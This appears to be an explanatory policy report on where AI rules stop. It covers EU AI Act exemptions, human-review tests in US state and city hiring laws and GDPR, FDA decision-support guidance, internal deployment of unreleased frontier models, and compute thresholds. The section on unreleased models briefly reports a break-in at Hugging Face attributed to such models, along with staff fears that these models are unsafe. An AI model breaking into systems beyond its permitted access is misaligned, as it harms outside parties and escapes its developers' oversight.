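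A provider also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless parts. The firm could sell one module that extracts skills from CVs, a second that compares them with the job description, and a third that books interviews with the best matches. The first and third might each pass the filter alone. But if the modules' joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the European Commission treats them as a single system and they lose their exemptions. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

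The same reasoning applies to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. If an agent's linked actions together serve a listed purpose, the Commission judges those actions as a whole.

This approach works best when one company sells all the parts. If the chain buys the three modules from different vendors and connects them itself, perhaps none of the vendors intended to build a ranking system. The chain would then probably be the provider of the combination under Article 25, even if no one there realises it. General-purpose agents are harder still, because an agent that chooses its own tools may have no hiring purpose until a recruiter types a request, long after its provider classified it.

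### Who checks an exemption

A provider can use the filter without prior approval from any authority. The provider's written assessment must state the system's intended purpose, why it is on the Annex III list, which condition it meets and why, and why it does no profiling.

The draft's short section on circumvention relies on checks after the fact. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine a classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also impose penalties if they find that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent those rules. These penalties seem to require evidence of motive, which may be hard to find if the provider has a plausible written assessment on file.

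During the 2026 amendment, the Commission proposed ending registration in the EU database for exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council kept a shorter version. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the current official list of required information, still includes the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition that the provider relies on. The legislators deleted two items: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and the member states where the system is available. The original wording of both is in *Annex II*, a copy of the list from the civil liberties group Statewatch.

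The case for ending registration is that these systems should, by definition, pose no significant risk, so publishing an entry for each one is a burden with little benefit. Authorities could still ask for the provider's written assessment. The case against is that authorities can only request an assessment for a system they know about. EU legislators called registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but accepted that the old form required too much information. In its draft, the Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy.

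The argument for keeping the register seems stronger, because without it there would be no public record of an exempted system. The deletions are harder to justify. A provider has to write out its full reasons anyway, so dropping a short summary saves little work. Outsiders will see that a firm relies on condition (a), but not why, and a national authority will have to find out separately whether the product is on sale in its country.

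Exempted systems for law enforcement and migration leave even less of a record. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, their entries go into a non-public section of the database and omit the condition the provider relies on for the exemption. With the list of member states also deleted, each entry contains only contact details, a product name, a purpose and a status.

Providers do not have to register systems that fall outside the Annex III uses, even though these can closely resemble exempt systems, which must be registered. The Commission considers that software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list may fall under Annex III but be exempt, so its provider would have to register it. Software that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements falls outside Annex III, so its provider would not. A provider that wants to avoid publicity therefore has a reason to argue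 that Annex III never covered its product. It is not yet known how many providers will use the exemption, because the classification rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027.

### Defence, research and open source

Article 2 of the Act excludes some systems whatever their risk. The exclusion for defence and national security depends on a system's purpose, not on who does the work, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. But the purpose must be exclusively military, defence or national security. If a contractor also sells its military image classifier to a police force, the Act applies to the police use, because ordinary law enforcement is not national security.

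The research exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university team could build a CV ranker to study bias without meeting the high-risk requirements, but the exclusion would no longer apply if a local employer began using the ranker to choose staff.

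Real-world tests have their own rules, including a testing plan. The 2026 amendment extended these rules from Annex III systems to AI in Section A products, so a company can test a high-risk medical device under supervision before meeting all the requirements for sale.

The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. An open-source CV ranker is therefore high-risk if its intended purpose is hiring. Normally, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and access it needs. Those who publish free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The provider of the finished hiring tool must still document how it works, even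 without their help.

### Systems already on the market

Many clearly high-risk systems will escape the high-risk rules because they will already be on the market when the rules start to apply, in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products. These systems stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

The amendment clarified that the date applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy. If the Californian firm lawfully sells a single copy of its CV ranker in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to new customers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launched an identical program a month later would have to meet all of them. The legislators wanted to give providers time to adapt and to avoid recertifying existing designs. But they set no end date for private customers, which gives providers a reason to launch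 early and then avoid changing the design.

How much this matters will depend on how authorities treat updates. A lift controller may stay the same for 20 years, but vendors of hiring software constantly release new features and may replace the underlying model every few months. If a new model counts as a significant design change, most commercial hiring tools would probably come under the rules fairly soon. Otherwise, the exemption could last for much of a product's life.

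Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. AI components of the EU's own large databases for borders, security and justice have until the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027.

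## Does putting a human in the decision take a system out of the rules?

Under the EU AI Act, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class. Several other laws apply only if software takes over enough of a decision, so an employer or lender may be able to avoid them by giving a person a larger part in it. How large that part must be depends on each law's wording. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". New York City regulates hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, California regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decisions, and Colorado has chosen the phrase "materially influence".

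The literal meanings of these terms are a poor guide to how broadly each applies in practice, because a court has interpreted "solely" broadly and a city agency has interpreted "substantially assist" narrowly. Read literally, "solely" would have the narrowest reach and "materially influence" the widest.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

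The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the city's own example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one is not a breach. But under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory, so a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues.

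A tool falls under the law if it derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, if it produces a score, classification or recommendation, and if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gave the last phrase a precise meaning in its final rule. An employer meets it by doing any of the following:

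- relying solely on the output
- giving the output more weight than any other single criterion
- using the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment

The test of weight is hard to apply. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight and seven other criteria, such as experience and references, 10% each. The score outweighs every other criterion, so the employer needs an audit. If the employer merges the seven into one "recruiter's assessment" worth 70%, that assessment outweighs the score and the tool seems to fall outside the law, although every applicant gets the same total as before. A tool whose score counts for exactly half, with an interview counting for the other half, would apparently fall outside it too. And a recruiter who considers a score and a CV together, with no fixed weights, may not know which mattered more.

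The department says in its published answers to common questions that the law applies at any point in the hiring process, so it applies to early screening as well as the final choice. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, written two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black quotes the lawyer K.C. Halm on a tool that leaves only 30 CVs for people to read. Halm thought the employer was arguably relying solely on the tool for everyone the tool had excluded. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, said recruiters often would not go through all the lowest-ranked applications by hand. An employer's claim that the interview is its main criterion may therefore be true only for the people it interviewed.

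The law exempts some uses no matter how much the software decides. For example, a tool that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply is exempt because they have not yet applied for a specific job. The employer, not the vendor, must ensure that an audit takes place, even though the vendor usually knows far more about the tool.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

Very few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops.

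The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice, some lawful and some not. The employer may not use such a tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but be withholding it. It may notify candidates by post or email, where the students could not see it, or have put the documents somewhere that nobody finds. An outsider cannot tell which reason applies, so the missing documents do not show that nearly every employer was breaking the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

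Fleischer-Black cites an estimate that about 75% of large companies use such tools. If that held for the 267 employers, about 200 would have a tool and about 186 of those would have no visible audit. Anywhere from none to all of those 186 could be breaking the law, depending on how each employer weighs the score, and that information isn't in any public document. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers have to comply.

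Of 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, which could mean that they had no tool or that they thought people had enough say in the decision. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others assured applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that alone does not exempt an employer from the law.

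There is better evidence that at least some employers put themselves outside the law's scope by citing their recruiters' role in decisions. Paul White, who audits workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside after the final rule came out in April 2023, saying they had enough human involvement. They may well have been right that the rule didn't cover them, but nobody outside those companies can check.

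The audits that did appear are probably not typical either. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an unfavorable audit, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. *Null Compliance* says the data are consistent with employers withholding unfavorable audits but do not prove it.

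*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them. That overstates their legal freedom, since the city's lawyers can take an employer to court for applying the definition wrongly, but it is a fair description of what happens if nobody questions the employer's decision.

### The Comptroller's audit

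The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department responsible for enforcement. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

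Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers and civil liberties advocates had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that prepares such audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.) The 17 problems therefore concern employers that accepted the law but complied badly, and provide no evidence about the far larger number that published nothing.

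The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they have never heard of, so a regulator that relies only on complaints and published audits would not see such evidence even if non-compliance were common.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which could help an inspector find out how much weight employers actually give a score. But it declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints, or to study why it receives so few complaints. Unless that changes, it will mostly interview employers that someone has already complained about.

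### California narrows its rule, Colorado replaces its law

An early draft from the CPPA, California's privacy agency, covered technology that processes personal information to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". The last phrase could easily have covered a ranked list that a recruiter consults. Businesses and others objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final text covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

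According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the agency also defined "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". A human reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The software therefore stays under the rules if a clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, but not if a trained recruiter with the authority to change the decision reads the whole file, however much the score sways her. In New York, the same recruiter's employer would need an audit if the score counted for more than any other factor.

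The argument for California's test is that it gives businesses a reason to train reviewers and let them disagree with the software. The test's weakness is that its three conditions cover only the reviewer's knowledge, procedure and powers, so a business whose reviewer meets them has no duties under these rules even if she agrees with the software every time. In a National Law Review commentary, one law firm tells companies that sufficient human involvement lets them avoid the "burdensome compliance activities", which include letting people opt out in some contexts and explaining how the technology contributed to a decision. Businesses have to comply from 1 January 2027.

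California's definition avoids one difficulty in the EU AI Act because it doesn't depend on whether software is AI. During the consultation, someone warned that leaving out the term "AI" would let companies claim that their software was AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA answered that the rules apply to any technology that uses computation to replace human decisions, including AI. A lender's hand-made points table could therefore be covered in California if a computer applied it without a qualified reviewer, even though it would not be an AI system under the EU Act.

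Colorado has instead chosen a wide scope and lighter duties. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, which covers automated technology that "materially influence[s]" consequential decisions about consumers. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, this means that the tool plays a meaningful role. On that reading, the law would still cover a CV ranker if a recruiter carefully reviewed its ranking, as long as the ranking mattered to the decision.

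Covered companies will have less to do than under the old law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the legislature dropped the duty to conduct impact assessments, and the new law concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review. Much of the new law concerns adverse outcomes, such as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to a service or gives them a materially worse price. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the required rules by then. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

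### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the article is read narrowly, a company could avoid it by having an employee sign off each case, or by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else.

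SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on the second argument. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and explained the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

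In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

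The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the bank could not have done so because it didn't know how the score worked.

Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. This is awkward for a credit agency, because whether its scores fall under Article 22 depends on how its customers behave.

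The judgment may not apply to every score that someone relies on. The gap the Court described arises when three parties are involved, such as an applicant, an agency and a bank. If a bank builds its own scoring model and a loan officer makes the final decision, the bank can explain both the score and the decision, so the argument for treating the score as a separate decision is weaker.

To see how the laws differ, suppose a company buys a tool that scores job applicants, and all four laws apply to it.

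| How the company uses the score | New York | California | Colorado | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a cut-off, unread | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trained recruiter reads every file, but the score counts most | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Possibly, if she draws strongly on the score |
| The same recruiter gives the score and the interview equal weight | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Less likely |

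The software is identical in all three rows, so its vendor could not tell from the product alone whether New York's law applies.

### Software that advises doctors

American medical law draws its line at a different point, before anyone has used the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some programs that advise clinicians out of the definition of a medical device, so their makers do not need to meet device requirements such as clearance before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that a program must meet:

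1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

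To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The program should also point out what is unusual or missing in the patient's own data. These measures are not enough for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to use the information.

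The FDA says, as an example, that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The rules do apply if the program uses the same data to predict an event within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical, so a maker whose program predicts events over the next week has to guess whether the rules apply.

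The new guidance is also more lenient about programs that make a single recommendation. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that software previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules. Now the FDA will not enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The rules still apply to these programs, however, and the guidance is not binding. A reasonable argument for the change is that adding implausible treatments to a list helps nobody. But a doctor who is shown only one option can accept it without having to choose among alternatives.

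This approach has an advantage over New York's, because a maker can largely settle whether the rules apply to a program before selling it. But the fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and supplies, so a program that comes with a good explanation stays outside the device rules even if busy doctors never open the explanation.

### How far human review protects people

All these exemptions assume that a person who can overrule the software will do so when it is wrong. But the FDA warns in its guidance that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which leads them to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. The agency says this automation bias grows when people must act quickly, so it does not exempt software used for urgent decisions. A recruiter with an afternoon to read 300 applications is also short of time, yet neither New York nor California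 sets a minimum time for review.

The finding in the SCHUFA case that banks refused almost everyone with a low score supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it seems to. The German court described the banks' practice. It did not measure how individual loan officers behaved, and some of the refusals may not have involved an officer. A low score may also have been a good reason to refuse.

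Even an exact count of how often reviewers overrule software would not show whether they correct its mistakes. Suppose a program rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and reviewers overturn 50 rejections. The overruling rate is 5% whether they overturn the 50 wrong rejections, which corrects every mistake, or 50 right ones, which leaves every mistake in place and adds 50 more. A useful test would give reviewers cases in which the software's errors are already known, and record how many errors they catch and how many good recommendations they overturn.

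None of the legal tests described here depends on such a result. New York's depends on how much weight the score carries, California's on the reviewer's competence and authority, and the FDA's on whether the reviewer could check the reasoning. These conditions are sensible, and a reviewer is unlikely to catch many errors without them. But meeting them does not show that the reviewer catches errors, so they support requiring review more than they support dropping other safeguards, such as a bias audit, once review is in place.

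## Do the rules reach AI models that are never released?

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models much as it regulates products, placing duties on a provider that puts a model "on the market". This normally means offering it to someone else through a chatbot, a download or a paid API. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff may never do this, so these duties may not apply to it. This exception can matter even though an unreleased model has few users, because those users may include the people building the next model.

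The exception matters more if developers don't release their strongest models. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that staff are discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

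These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary first posted in December 2025, cites two figures that are more precise. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and the evaluation group METR estimated in May 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Both figures describe a temporary lead, which could become permanent if companies stop releasing their best models.

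Unreleased models can also harm outsiders. Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

### What "placing on the market" leaves out

Article 2 of the Act covers an AI system once its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, which means first supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. On a plain reading, a company does not place a model on the market by giving it to its own engineers.

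An internal coding assistant is an AI system, so the Act may well cover it from the day engineers start using it. But coding is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, so almost no duties would apply to it. The duties that suit a powerful internal model are those for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, but only if the model itself counts as being on the market.

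### The arguments for and against coverage

One argument that the rules cover unreleased models relies on a broad reading of "placing on the market". The Commission's handbook on product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation includes use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a company that gives its engineers a model would be supplying it for commercial use. Pistillo doubts this reading because "placing on the market" would then mean nearly the same as "putting into service", and legislators presumably used two phrases for a reason.

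Pistillo finds an argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive. Under that recital, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. A model can do little by itself. To write code or run experiments, it needs software that connects it to the company's files, computers and tools. Nearly every useful internal model is therefore part of a system, and the developer puts that system into service when staff begin to use it.

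Exempting internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would also have an odd result. The Act would cover an in-house tool that runs on a narrow, weak model but not one that runs on the company's most powerful model. This is less serious than it sounds, because the Act imposes few duties for most in-house tools anyway.

The main difficulty with the argument from recital 97 is that the same recital says the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service to third parties,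 or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example in support of the broad reading but quotes only the words "used for internal processes", which makes the example look wider than it is.

The answer therefore depends largely on what counts as "essential". A model that answers customers' support requests or maintains the code of a chatbot the company sells could easily be essential to a service. A model that devises training methods for a successor is harder to classify, because the later product may depend on it but no customer has received anything yet. The guidelines give no example of this kind.

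Recital 97 also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This supports covering unreleased models, but a recital can only help interpret the articles, not override them. The exclusion for scientific research probably makes little difference, since Pistillo argues that it does not cover research aimed at improving products.

Even under the broad readings, the rules apply only to use in the EU or on its market. A developer with engineers in Dublin would find it harder to deny such use than one whose whole team works in California. The rule on foreign systems whose output is used in the EU might cover research results sent to a European office, but it refers only to systems, not models.

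Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply to internal deployment in most cases, but calls the question open. Apollo Research, in its summary of the analysis, also says that uncertainties remain about general-purpose models. The case for coverage seems fairly strong for models that help run a product, but is much weaker for models that only researchers use.

### Duties that begin before release

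A developer that intends to sell a model has duties well before the sale. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities. The developer should estimate the computation before that run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects the model to cross the threshold for systemic risk. It must then assess and reduce the risks throughout the lifecycle, including during any internal use before release. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to report how they have used a model to develop other models.

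The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

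Some unreleased models may already be covered because the European Commission treats everything a provider later does with a pre-trained model as further development of the same model. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If that version came from the same pre-training run as a Claude model on sale in the EU, it is arguably part of a model already on the market. If it came from a new run, it is a new model, and the dispute about internal use applies to it. Outsiders usually can't tell which run a version came from.

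The table applies these readings to a developer whose model is large enough for systemic risk.

| What the developer does | Do the duties for models apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to the model in the EU | Yes |
| Uses it internally for six months, then releases it in the EU | Yes, including before release |
| Never releases it, but runs a paid EU service with it | Probably |
| Never releases it, and uses it in Dublin only to research a successor | Disputed |
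| Never releases it, and uses it only in California for research | Probably not |

A developer that has not decided whether to release a model could move between the second row and the last two. It could say it is not yet a provider, because it has placed nothing on the market.

### How the computation thresholds work

The EU sorts general-purpose models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative. For example, a model trained with ten times as much compute is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

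The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but not by citing its safeguards, which the Commission regards as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same two figures. The Commission has apparently not revised the guidelines since July 2025.

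For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the computation, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). The formula multiplies by 6 because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. It suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but would overstate the total for a model that uses only some of them at a time.

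In the table, the first two rows are the Commission's own examples and the last two are hypothetical.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Above the general-purpose threshold |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, below the systemic-risk threshold |
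| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

The 600-million-parameter model is less than a sixth the size of the one above it, but crosses the lower threshold because it was trained on far more text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at about 111 billion parameters. Developers can also calculate training compute from the number of chips and the hours they run. Under the assumptions in one of the Commission's examples, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over 23 days.

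The estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that is actually just over the threshold.

The European Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, although training a new general-purpose model with that much compute would create a presumption of systemic risk. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

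The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit.

### What the count misses

The thresholds don't count computation at the time of use. A model can do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and keeping the best. The 70-billion-parameter model has the same training compute whether it takes a second or a whole night to answer. This matters for internal deployment because a developer can give its own researchers far more computation per question than most customers would pay for.

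The European Commission also leaves out some computation that developers use before release, such as failed experiments and safety evaluations. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the larger model's training does not count towards the small one's total. If a company keeps a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for internal use and sells a small model distilled from it, the small model could stay under the systemic-risk threshold despite having much of the larger one's ability. The Commission does count the computation for generating training examples that are not public, including those the developer discards.

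Improved training methods also weaken the link between computation and ability, since a newer model may match an older one with a fraction of the computation. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy. It can adjust the threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. It also works equally well for a model that nobody outside the company will ever use, so it could support a rule that applies whether or not a model is put on the market.

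### A protein model in the gap

A released model can also escape oversight. ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins instead of human language. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest, which helps researchers design new proteins for medicine. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 could also help someone develop a biological weapon, and that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

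The gap arises because a model must count as general-purpose before it can count as a systemic risk. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all within protein science, and it does not generate human language. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" as an example of what is normally out of scope. Yet Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria for designating systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The legislators seem to have had such models in mind, but the general-purpose requirement may exclude them.

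Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version exceeds the lower threshold, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure is doubtful, because they give this version 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, and 6 × parameters × tokens is only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. To reach their figure, the model would have had to train on its data about 165 times. The figure is a much better fit for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which anyone can download, may therefore miss the general-purpose criterion on computation as well as on language.

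The evidence of danger is also limited. The researchers judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they relied on its documentation and did no experiments. They cite other specialists who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. This uncertainty is a reason to require a risk assessment, but perhaps not yet a reason to restrict access.

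The quickest remedy would be for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 itself. The guidelines leave some room for this because they allow a model, in exceptional cases, to count as general-purpose without meeting the usual criterion. The Commission could also rewrite the language requirement. A more robust but slower remedy would be to amend the Act so that a model can be a systemic risk without being general-purpose.

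### California and New York

California's SB 53 (2025) avoids the dispute about markets because it expressly mentions internal use. As Pistillo notes, it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use of" their frontier models. The law defines a frontier model by training compute above 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle these risks, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use.

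Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, close to California's law. It appears to include the same duty to manage risks from internal use, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states cover fewer models than the EU's systemic-risk rules do. The 400-billion-parameter model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, is above the EU threshold but below the states' threshold, and ESM3 is far below it. For models above 10²⁶, a developer in California must still do the assessment if it keeps the model in-house. But the developer does the assessment itself and can assess only what it observes. A developer's own monitoring also has a limited scope. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial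 and error) of its strongest models.

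## How complete are governments' lists of their own AI?

Several governments publish lists of the AI their own offices use, partly so that the public can see where software influences decisions about people. The US federal inventory is the best case for judging how complete such a list is, because auditors have compared parts of it with what agencies actually run. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), it began with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.)

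### What US agencies have to list

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, takes its definition of AI from section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The definition's five overlapping parts cover systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight or that learn from experience; systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception or planning; systems designed to think or act like a human; techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task; and systems designed to act rationally.

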